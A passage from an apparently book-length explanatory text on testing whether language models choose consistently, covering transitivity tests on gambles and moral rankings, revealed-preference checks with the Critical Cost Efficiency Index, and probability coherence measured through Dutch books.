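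Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first answers suggested this habit. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Student 1 picked a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, yet picked e over a 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight broke weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly according to Tversky's test. One student described the habit exactly in an interview afterwards. Asked whether it could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

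Later researchers disputed the result. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution and that only one student's violation was significant under the right one. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against the mixture model, and again only one student violated it significantly. Student 1 broke six of the model's 20 inequalities, but all by small amounts that a person whose rankings varied could easily have produced by chance in 20 trials per pair.

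Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce, and both came from the same person. To check that their test could detect violations, they simulated data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that broke the mixture model. The test detected 76.6 per cent of them. This figure is the test's power, the chance that it detects a real inconsistency.

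Researchers still disagree about whether people's preferences run in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed other lotteries to provoke circles and found that a circle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered transitive explanations. This history matters for tests of language models because the same answers can count as circular or transitive, depending on which rule the tester chooses.

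### Bayes factors

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave Tversky's gambles to language models and applied both rules. They measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one statistical model divided by their probability under another:

Bayes factor = probability of the answers if the rule holds / probability of the answers if any choice probabilities are possible

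A factor of 5 means that the answers are five times as probable under the rule as without it. Following a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, Song and colleagues treated a factor above 3.16 (the square root of 10) as substantial evidence for the rule, a factor below 0.316 (1 divided by the square root of 10) as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

The Bayes factor has a maximum, which matters for interpreting their results. Suppose the rule for a single pair is that a language model picks A over B at least half the time. If the model picks A in all 20 trials, its answers fit the rule perfectly, but they also fit half of the possibilities under the unrestricted alternative. The Bayes factor is therefore only about 2, and more trials would not raise it further. With five gambles, weak stochastic transitivity allows about 12 per cent of all possible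 sets of choice probabilities, and the mixture model allows about 5 per cent. If all possibilities start with equal weight, as is usual, the highest possible factors are about 8.5 and 20.

### Sixty thousand choices by Llama models

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, half of them base models and half trained to chat or follow instructions. The smallest had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) and the largest had 70 billion. They used five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky and two from a 2014 study. A typical question offered a choice between a 29.17 per cent chance of $25.43 and a 33.33 per cent chance of $24.16.

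Each set contains ten pairs, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders, giving 20 questions per set. They used six formats, writing the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes as bare numbers, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. They repeated every question with ten random seeds, numbers that determine how the software draws tokens. Each language model therefore made 6,000 choices (20 questions × 5 sets × 6 formats × 10 seeds), and all ten models together made 60,000.

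The researchers then pooled the two orders, which gave 20 choices per pair. They calculated 600 Bayes factors, one for each of the two rules in every combination of language model, gamble set and format. Only 11 showed substantial evidence against a rule, ten against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none from a base model. Six occurred when the question combined percentages with a dollar sign, although this format gave the same information as the others.

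Song and colleagues conclude that the language models generally satisfied transitivity. They hypothesize that training for conversation may have caused the exceptions by making answers more varied.

The results come from old language models. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. The models also had to answer in one token, because some base models would otherwise ramble, at times choosing both gambles in turn and then neither. This kept them from comparing the gambles in writing first. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of several axioms, including transitivity, but substantially fewer in language models that used additional reasoning tokens.

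One gamble set may also be flawed. In Tversky's original set, the chances of winning rise steadily from 8/24 to 16/24 as the prizes fall. In the version that Song and colleagues print, the last two gambles have chances of only 10/24 and 11/24, so both offer a smaller prize and a lower chance of winning than the third gamble. Unless this is a misprint, several choices in that set had an obvious answer and were unlikely to reveal circular preferences.

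### A model that always picks the first gamble

Song and colleagues do not discuss a more serious difficulty, and the following analysis is not theirs. Consider a language model that always picks whichever gamble comes first in the question. It picks A over B in all ten runs that list A first, and B over A in all ten runs that list B first. Once the two orders are pooled, every pair stands at 10 out of 20. Each probability is ½, and since

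½ + ½ − ½ = ½

is below 1, the choices satisfy the mixture model easily. They look just like the choices of someone who draws one of the 120 possible rankings at random each time. But this language model has no ranking, and it would make the same choices if the prizes and the chances were blank.

The Bayes factor makes the problem worse, because the factor for the mixture model can be higher for a language model with no preferences than for one that follows a single ranking in every trial. The always-first language model, which has no preferences, gets a factor of about 19, close to the ceiling, because probabilities of ½ lie well inside the region that the inequalities allow. A language model that always follows one ranking gets a lower factor because its probabilities lie at the edge of that region. If P(AB) and P(BC) are both 1, the mixture model requires P(AC) to be exactly 1 as well,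 and 20 trials cannot establish that. For weak stochastic transitivity, the language model with a fixed ranking reaches the ceiling of about 8.5, while the always-first model gets a factor of exactly 1, since data this symmetrical favour no ranking over any circle.

This casts doubt on two of the study's findings. Song and colleagues report that the mixture model consistently described the base models' choices better, as one would expect if the order of the gambles decided many of those choices. They also report that only chat and instruct models violated transitivity. This could mean that training for conversation makes preferences less consistent, or that the base models had no preferences definite enough to form a circle. The pooled results can't show which explanation is right.

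Even real circular preferences can disappear in this way. Suppose the order of the options decides two thirds of a language model's answers, and in the remaining third the model attends to the gambles and always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. After pooling, A beats B in half of the order-driven answers and in all of the others, for a total of ⅔. B also beats C ⅔ of the time, while A beats C only ⅓ of the time. These probabilities match those of Jim's adviser, so they fit the mixture model. They still violate weak stochastic transitivity, which a test would detect given enough trials.

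Nobody has shown that the Llama models always chose the first option, but it is plausible. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the language models it tested generally gave different answers when the two options changed places. Researchers can detect this by comparing the answers to both orders before pooling them. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) do this by scoring transitivity separately from commutativity, the requirement that a preference stay the same when the options swap places. A language model that always chose the first option would fail commutativity on every pair.

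### Ranking moral wrongs

A later study by some of the same researchers treated the two orders separately. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. They asked the models which of two situations was morally worse. In one situation, for example, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, and in another a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

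Each situation violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. Pairing each principle with every other gives 21 choices. The researchers used six groups of situations, from the most to the least severe, and presented each group in two orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each language model.

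The researchers read off the probabilities the software gave to "1" and "2", the labels of the two situations, instead of letting it draw a token. If "1" had a probability of 0.7 and "2" had 0.3, they recorded a 0.7 probability of choosing situation 1. They therefore did not need to repeat any question, and they avoided the sampling error that comes with 20 trials per pair.

They compared the choice probabilities with three statistical models of transitivity:

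- The weak utility model is weak stochastic transitivity under another name. The choices must fit a single ranking, but each pair needs only a probability of at least ½ in the right direction.
- The high certainty model also requires a single ranking, and every pair must follow it with a probability of at least 0.9.
- The general random utility model is the mixture model. Because the simple inequality isn't sufficient for seven options, the researchers checked by computer whether a weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce all 21 probabilities.

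The table gives the number of sets, out of 12, that satisfied each of them.

| Language model | Single ranking | Single ranking, decisively | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, whereas deciding all 21 pairs by coin toss would produce one only 0.24 per cent of the time. But most of the preferences were weak. Only eight sets followed a ranking decisively, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's choices usually fitted a ranking, but never decisively.

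The low numbers for the mixture model call for some caution. Wasson and colleagues take them as a sign that the language models were not drawing on several rankings. But the test made almost no allowance for small deviations, and the mixture model is strict about probabilities near 1. Values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 describe a very firm ranking, yet they break the inequality, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is more than 1. Only five of GPT-5.2's sets passed the mixture model, so at least one of its six decisive sets must have failed it.

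GPT-5.2's two failures to fit a single ranking look like a real circle, because they involved the same three situations, from the same severity group, in both orders. The situations were a staff member talking over a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying that he would never buy an American product. DeepSeek's choices formed a circle among the same three situations, again in both orders, so position alone can't explain it. The preferences behind DeepSeek's circle may have been slight, however, because a probability of 0.51 is enough to complete a circle.

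Elsewhere, the order of the situations had a large effect. Across five language models and six severity groups, swapping the two situations changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in three of its six groups. The results for Grok, Gemini and Llama 4 changed in every group. In one of Grok's groups, physical care went from the most serious violation to the second least serious, and the rest of the ranking almost completely reversed.

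A language model that always picked the first situation would reverse all its choices in this way. If the questions listed the principles in a fixed sequence, its choices would also form a perfect, decisive ranking in each order. Testing each order separately would not expose such a model, so a tester also has to compare the two rankings.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each language model's 12 sets, as many studies of AI morality do. For four of the five language models, the averages were consistent with both the single ranking and the mixture model. All four averages placed physical care first and loyalty last, as most people in an earlier study had. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Wasson and colleagues claim the same for GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show that its averaged ranking appeared in one severity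 group, in both orders.

Averaging can turn choices that break the mixture model into choices that satisfy it, but it cannot do the reverse, because the average of two mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. Averaging can, however, turn choices that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity into choices that violate it. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a single ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a circle.

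The rankings may reflect the severity of the violations rather than moral principles. In every group, human raters had judged the violation of physical care to be more serious than the violation of loyalty, so a language model that ranked situations only by severity would also place physical care above loyalty. This doesn't affect the test for circles, which requires only that the 21 choices be consistent with a single ranking. An earlier study of about forty language models, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), was more favourable, finding that at least one model from each major provider behaved as if it had approximately stable moral principles.

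Wasson and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, recorded only the first token of each answer, before any reasoning. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide token probabilities, and they switched off reasoning in the language models that had it. They consider it an open question whether letting the models reason before answering would make their choices more transitive.

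## Testing choices made under a budget

A purchase under a budget involves far more comparisons than a choice between two gambles, because the buyer has turned down everything else the money could have bought. Economists call the preferences inferred from such purchases revealed preferences, and have long used them to check whether shoppers choose consistently. By 2023, some economists were giving the same test to language models.

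The tester sets prices and an income, and the model picks a bundle, meaning a quantity of each good. Then the prices change and the model picks again. Suppose the goods are coffee and tea and the model has $10 to spend in each round:

| Round | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Bundle bought | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $8 |

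In round 1, the model spent $10 on 4 coffees and 2 teas when it could have bought 2 coffees and 4 teas for $8. Economists say that the bundle it bought is revealed preferred to the one it rejected. If more is always better, the preference must also be strict, because the model could have bought the rejected bundle and spent the remaining $2 on something extra. In round 2, the model made the opposite choice, although the bundle it rejected was again $2 cheaper, so the two purchases contradict each other.

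The test needs the assumption that more is better, because without it a tester could explain any purchases by supposing that the model has no preference among the options.

Contradictions can also run through a chain of purchases. In the next example, the model again has $10 a round and spends all of it on one good:

| Round | Apple | Loaf | Cheese | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | 5 apples |
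| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | 5 loaves |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | 5 cheeses |

Five loaves would have cost $5 in round 1, so the model prefers the apples to the loaves. By the same reasoning, it prefers the loaves to the cheeses and the cheeses to the apples, which makes a circle. A tester has to compare all three rounds to find it, because no two of them contradict each other. In round 2, for instance, five apples would have cost $15, so buying loaves doesn't show how the model ranks them against apples.

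The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids circles of preference of any length. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) defines a violation as a chain of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next, the last is revealed preferred to the first, and at least one of these preferences is strict.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function could explain them all. The function must be continuous, increase with the quantity of every good, and give each bundle bought at least as high a value as any other bundle the buyer could have afforded.

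The theorem works by turning the question into a set of inequalities. Give each round t two numbers, a utility u(t) for the bundle bought and a positive number λ(t) for what an extra dollar was worth in that round. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when numbers exist such that, for every pair of rounds s and t,

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at round t's prices − amount spent in round t)

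For the coffee and tea, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 both ways, so the inequalities are

u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2)

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ(1) − 2λ(2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

When suitable numbers do exist, they can be used to build a utility function. A bundle's score is the lowest value, across all rounds, of u(t) + λ(t) × (its cost at round t's prices − amount spent in round t). A bundle that was affordable in round t can't score above u(t), because the bracket is then zero or negative, and the inequalities guarantee that the bundle bought in that round scores exactly u(t). This function also has diminishing returns, so assuming diminishing returns doesn't make the test stricter.

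### The Critical Cost Efficiency Index

A single careless purchase can violate GARP, so researchers usually also report a score. The most common is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). To calculate it, the tester multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a bundle as rejected only if it would have been affordable on the smaller budget. Shrinking the budgets removes comparisons, and the CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains.

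In the coffee and tea example, setting e to 0.9 cuts each budget to $9. Each rejected bundle costs $8, so the contradiction remains. Setting e to 0.8 cuts each budget to $8, exactly the cost of the rejected bundle, so neither preference is strict. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. For the apples, loaves and cheeses, the CCEI is 0.5.

The CCEI can be 1 even when the purchases violate GARP. This happens when a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because any cut to the budget removes that comparison. Andrews, who proposes scoring and training models on measures like this one, proves that such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the model spends its whole income, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income.

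### GPT-3.5 and the hundred points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two goods at prices such as "1 point = X units". Each run had 25 rounds with random prices. There were four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. GPT-3.5 completed 100 runs for each pair, making 10,000 choices in total.

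The researchers also recruited 347 Americans and changed the task in two ways. One version reversed the price labels, so that "1 point = 2 units" would become "0.5 points = 1 unit". The other offered eleven ready-made bundles instead of a free choice. The table shows average CCEIs.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reversed | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
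| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 outscored people on all four pairs of goods, and between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs contained no violation. In earlier studies, people had an average CCEI of 0.918. A higher temperature made no clear difference to the score, although nearly 10 per cent of the responses were invalid at the highest setting.

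GPT-3.5 scored lower on the altered versions. Reversing the price labels did not change any of the budgets, but 88 per cent of the runs in the self-or-stranger task then scored below 0.9. People's scores also fell, but by less. GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores therefore apply only to one way of stating prices and one way of answering.

### Random choosers

A high score is only impressive if a model choosing at random would have scored lower. In the coffee and tea example, a model that divides its $10 at random contradicts itself only if it spends more than two thirds of the money on the more expensive good in both rounds. The probability of this is ⅓ × ⅓, or one in nine, so the model would pass eight times out of nine. If one budget line lies entirely inside the other, because income has risen or all prices have fallen, no purchases can contradict each other and every model passes.

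More rounds make the test harder to pass because there are more pairs of choices that could conflict. Chen and colleagues used 25 rounds, which give 300 pairs, and 99.9 per cent of the random choosers in their simulations violated GARP at least once. The test therefore had plenty of power to detect purely random choice.

Using only two goods still makes the test easier to pass than it needs to be, because every violation then includes a pair of rounds that directly contradict each other. A circle like the one with apples, loaves and cheeses cannot occur without such a pair. Andrews suggests that GARP would be more demanding with more goods and more budgets.

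Random choosers also poorly represent a decision-maker whose tastes change. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, describes a shopper with two moods, Hyde and Jekyll. Hyde spends 98 per cent of the budget on the second of three goods, and Jekyll spends 98 per cent on the third. Hyde shops first, at prices of 1, 1 and 0.1. If Jekyll then faces prices of 1, 0.1 and 1, the purchases contradict each other badly and the CCEI is about 0.2. If Jekyll faces prices of 0.1, 1 and 1 instead, there is no contradiction, even though the shopper's tastes change just as much. A random chooser would fail both versions equally often, because the versions differ only in which good is cheap. A power check based on random choosers would therefore rate the two designs as equally good.

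### Rules that pass without any preferences

Consider a program that always spends half its budget on each good. At the prices in the coffee and tea example, it would buy 2.5 coffees and 5 teas in round 1, then 5 coffees and 2.5 teas in round 2. Each bundle would have cost $12.50 in the other round, so there is no contradiction. There never will be one, at any prices. Two amounts with a fixed total have the largest possible product when they are equal, so the program always buys the affordable bundle with the highest value of

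utility = quantity of coffee × quantity of tea

Its CCEI is exactly 1 after 25 rounds, as is the CCEI of a program that always spends everything on the first good or one that always buys equal quantities of both. None of these programs needs information about what the goods are. Adding rounds or goods doesn't lower their scores, because a fixed rule of this kind maximises some utility function however many there are.

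Such a rule can be plainly foolish. If two shops sell the same loaf for $1 and $2, the half-and-half program spends $5 at each and gets 7.5 loaves, when spending all $10 at the cheaper shop would buy 10. The program still passes because GARP treats the loaves as two different goods.

Chen and colleagues knew that GPT-3.5 might be choosing mechanically, so they checked whether it bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose. On a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, GPT-3.5 averaged between −0.95 and −0.99, and people between −0.67 and −0.83. But the half-and-half program, which always spends half the budget on each good, would score exactly −1, because doubling a good's price halves the quantity that half the budget buys. The program would therefore appear highly responsive to prices even though it ignores them when dividing the budget.

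They also estimated GPT-3.5's preferences by fitting utility functions with two parameters: α, the weight on one of the two goods, and ρ, which measures how readily the chooser replaces one good with the other. A ρ of 1 means the goods are perfect substitutes, and a ρ of 0 gives fixed shares of spending.

| Goods | α, people | α, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
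| Money now or later | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Self or stranger | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

People's numbers depend on the goods. For example, people care more about their own money than a stranger's, and they treat money now and money in a month as almost interchangeable. GPT-3.5's numbers are all close to one half.

This suggests an explanation that the researchers do not consider. If α and ρ are both exactly one half, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to what each point buys. When a point buys 3 units of one good or 1 unit of the other, this means 75 points for the first and 25 for the second. GPT-3.5 could have calculated this from the two numbers in the question without considering what it was buying. The estimates don't prove that it did, since they are averages over many choices. But this calculation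 would produce the table automatically, whereas four separate preferences would produce it only if they were nearly the same.

However, a model that follows a mechanical rule passes only if it applies the rule consistently. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse with reversed prices because it fell back on an even split, a phrase common in its training text. This can only partly explain the result, because a model that always split the points evenly would have scored 1. The low scores must have come from departing from the rule or switching between rules.

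### Newer models and different ways of asking

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risky-asset and self-or-stranger tasks with two large newer models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the standard version, the models answered 25 rounds one at a time, with the earlier rounds still in view. In one variation, the researchers put all 25 rounds in one prompt, and in another they offered 21 ready-made options per round. Each average below is from 100 runs, with the risky-asset score given first, then the self-or-stranger score.

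| Model | Standard version | All rounds in one prompt | Ready-made options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

The large models were close to perfect in every question format. GPT-3.5's weakness with ready-made options was gone within about two years, in GPT-4o, but the small models still had it. Putting every round into one prompt hurt the small models even more. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because it left less room to work through the rounds in sequence.

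The standard version may also have made it easier for the models to choose consistently. A model that can see its last ten allocations can copy the pattern, and the models also saw a worked example before they started. According to Wang and colleagues, including an example affected the CCEI in the self-or-stranger task but not in the risky-asset task.

Studies disagree about whether assigning a model a role changes its consistency. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found substantially lower compliance with GARP when the prompt told the model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist. Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas on four models and two tasks, and none of the 112 comparisons with the standard version showed a significant change. Their personas varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation, and the prompts described the typical duties of each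 occupation. The two studies used different role prompts, which could account for the difference. Finding out would require testing both sets of prompts on the same models.

### Moral answers under a budget

A budget can limit things other than money. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, the economist Avner Seror limited the answers a model could give to a moral questionnaire. The model rated its agreement, from 0 to 5, with each of five statements, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings and that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society.

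In a typical round, each step of agreement with the first statement used two points, each step of agreement with the others used one, and the answers had to use exactly 12. Agreeing more strongly with the first statement therefore meant agreeing less with something else. The best answer to a moral question isn't always the strongest agreement, so in other rounds the model used its points to disagree with some or all of the statements. Pairing the 32 combinations of agreement and disagreement with five sets of point values gave 160 rounds. In each round, the model picked from 100 sets of answers drawn at random from those that fitted the budget.

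Because the answers on each list were drawn at random, a model's preferred answers may be missing, so even a model with firm moral preferences could be forced to make contradictory choices. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5 per cent level if at most 5 per cent of the simulated choosers scored at least as high as the model.

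Of 39 models tested in October 2024, seven passed. Every provider had at least one model that passed, which is the basis for the study's favourable conclusion. But none of the models satisfied GARP outright, and for the other 32 the test could not rule out random choice at this level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed. Seven is more than luck would usually produce, although one or two of the seven may still have passed by luck. The seven included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while many larger models failed.

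Some of the failures came from choosing at random. One model's notes described a choice as random, and several models picked "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to the same thing because the options were in random order. The CCEI detected this habit, which the transitivity tests would have missed because they pooled gambles.

Habitually choosing answers near the middle of the scale could also have helped a model pass. The seven models that passed had estimated ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. A model that always chose the set of answers nearest the midpoint would be maximising a utility function that falls with distance from 2.5. It should therefore do much better than a random chooser, even if its choices did not depend on whether a question was about honesty, privacy or anything else.

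### What a score of 0.8 means

Many researchers say that a CCEI of 0.8 means wasting 20 per cent of one's income. This seems right in the coffee and tea example. If the model had bought each bundle in the other round, it would have paid $16 in total instead of $20 for the same drinks, or 20 per cent less.

The match is a coincidence of that example, as one of Echenique's shows. Scaled up to a budget of $10, it looks like this:

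| Round | Price of first good | Price of second good | Bundle bought | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $1 | 4 and 8 units | $5 |
| 2 | $1 | $0.50 | 10 and 0 units | $8 |

Swapping these purchases would cut the total from $20 to $13, a saving of 35 per cent, but the CCEI is again 0.8. Breaking any one link removes the circle, so the CCEI depends only on the link that is easiest to break, here the $8 one, however bad the other is. Echenique argues that "waste" cannot mean paying more than necessary for a given amount of utility, because no utility function fits the choices.

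Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index with a more careful definition. A CCEI of 0.8 means that, under some sensible utility function, the buyer could not have saved noticeably more than 20 per cent in any round and still reached the same utility. It also means that, under every sensible utility function, the buyer could have saved about that much in at least one round. This is much weaker than claiming that the buyer wasted a fifth of the money. Echenique accepts this reading and recommends that others adopt its wording.

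It also makes the CCEI a measure of the worst round. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes the index as taking the share of the budget wasted in each period and keeping only the largest. Echenique's main objection is to the results of ranking people by such a number. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each shop ten times, with the same two moods. Alice is in her usual mood nine times out of ten, while Bob's mood changes every time. Most people would call Alice more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8 because her one lapse is as bad as any of his. In another example, moving a shopper's two moods further apart raises the CCEI from 0.42 to almost 0.50, so the more erratic shopper looks more rational.

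The same problem affects language models' scores. GPT-3.5's average of 0.780 for meat and tomatoes with ready-made options could reflect one bad choice in a typical run or bad choices throughout. An index by Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks helps to tell these apart by measuring the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another. Alice would score 0.9 and Bob 0.5. Chen and colleagues calculated this index and two others for the standard version of their task, and GPT-3.5 outscored people on all three.

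Another measure is the money pump index, which Echenique and two colleagues proposed in 2011. It measures how much a trader could make from the contradiction. In the coffee and tea example, the trader would buy each bundle in the round when it costs $8 and sell it to the model in the round when the model pays $10 for it. The profit is $4 on sales of $20, or 20 per cent. In the example where swapping saves $7, it is 35 per cent. The index has a clear monetary meaning, and Andrews notes that it is positive exactly when GARP fails, so ties cannot hide a violation. However, it can jump when a choice changes only slightly, which is a drawback for training models.

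Echenique concedes that the money pump index does not solve the ranking problem, because the shopper whose moods were further apart would lose less to the trader. He suggests that there may be too many ways to be irrational for one number to capture, and advises researchers to report several measures along with the weaknesses of each.

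## Probability judgements that must fit together

The rules of probability fix exact relations between numbers, so probabilities give a tester more to check than choices do. Most tests use a few rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- A part is no more probable than the whole. If A can happen only when B happens, P(A) ≤ P(B). People break this rule in the Linda problem.
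- Conditional probabilities multiply: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

Other rules follow from these. One that several studies use is the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

If the chance of a drought is 50 per cent, and the chance of famine is 40 per cent with a drought and 10 per cent without one, the overall chance of famine must be 25 per cent.

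A tester who checks answers two at a time can miss contradictions. Suppose three parties contest an election that only one can win, and a model gives each a 40 per cent chance. Any two of these answers are compatible, but the three add up to 120 per cent.

### The largest guaranteed loss

De Finetti proved that stated probabilities avoid every Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) if and only if they all fit into one probability distribution. A tester can therefore check all the stated probabilities together, for any finite list of events whose logical relations the tester knows.

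One half of the theorem, that coherent probabilities never allow a sure profit, is easy to prove. If the probabilities come from a single distribution, every bet priced at them has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that averages zero can't make money in every outcome. Proving the other half, that incoherent probabilities always allow a sure profit, takes more mathematics.

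To find the best Dutch book, Andrews uses a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The tester lists the possible outcomes in enough detail to settle every event. A bettor then picks a stake b(i) for each event i, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it. A bet on an event with stated probability p(i) costs b(i) × p(i) and pays b(i) if the event happens. The program looks for the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible:

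L = max over stakes of (min over outcomes j of Σ b(i) × (M(i,j) − p(i))), with Σ |b(i)| ≤ 1

Here M(i,j) is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Coherent probabilities give L = 0.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. The bettor stakes half a unit against each, so both stakes are −½:

- If it rains, the profit is −½ × (1 − 0.6) − ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05.
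- If it stays dry, the profit is −½ × (0 − 0.6) − ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05.

If the unit is one dollar, the bettor makes 5 cents whatever the weather. With the three parties, the bettor's best plan is to stake a third of a unit against each, which guarantees a profit of about 0.067 units.

Limiting the total stakes makes L a usable score. Without a limit, a bettor with any sure profit could make it arbitrarily large by raising all the stakes in proportion. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets no limit, so it treats a Dutch book as either present or absent.

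L can also be understood without reference to betting. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) prove that it equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. The rain forecasts, for example, become coherent at 0.55 and 0.45, a change of 0.05 each. Adding events to the list can raise L but never lower it, so two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

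### Answers that lean towards the middle

The incoherence of early language models had a regular pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics and society. The models gave separate probabilities for each event and for combinations such as "A and B" or "B and not A". The researchers then combined the answers into eight sums that should all equal zero, including these two:

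P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Sums of people's probability judgements average close to zero when they have as many plus terms as minus terms. Sums with one more plus term than minus terms come out too high, and sums with two more come out about twice as high. The language models' errors followed the same pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. A person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens, and mixes the count with a prior assumption that pulls the estimate towards one half. The average judgement is then

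(N × p + β) / (N + 2β)

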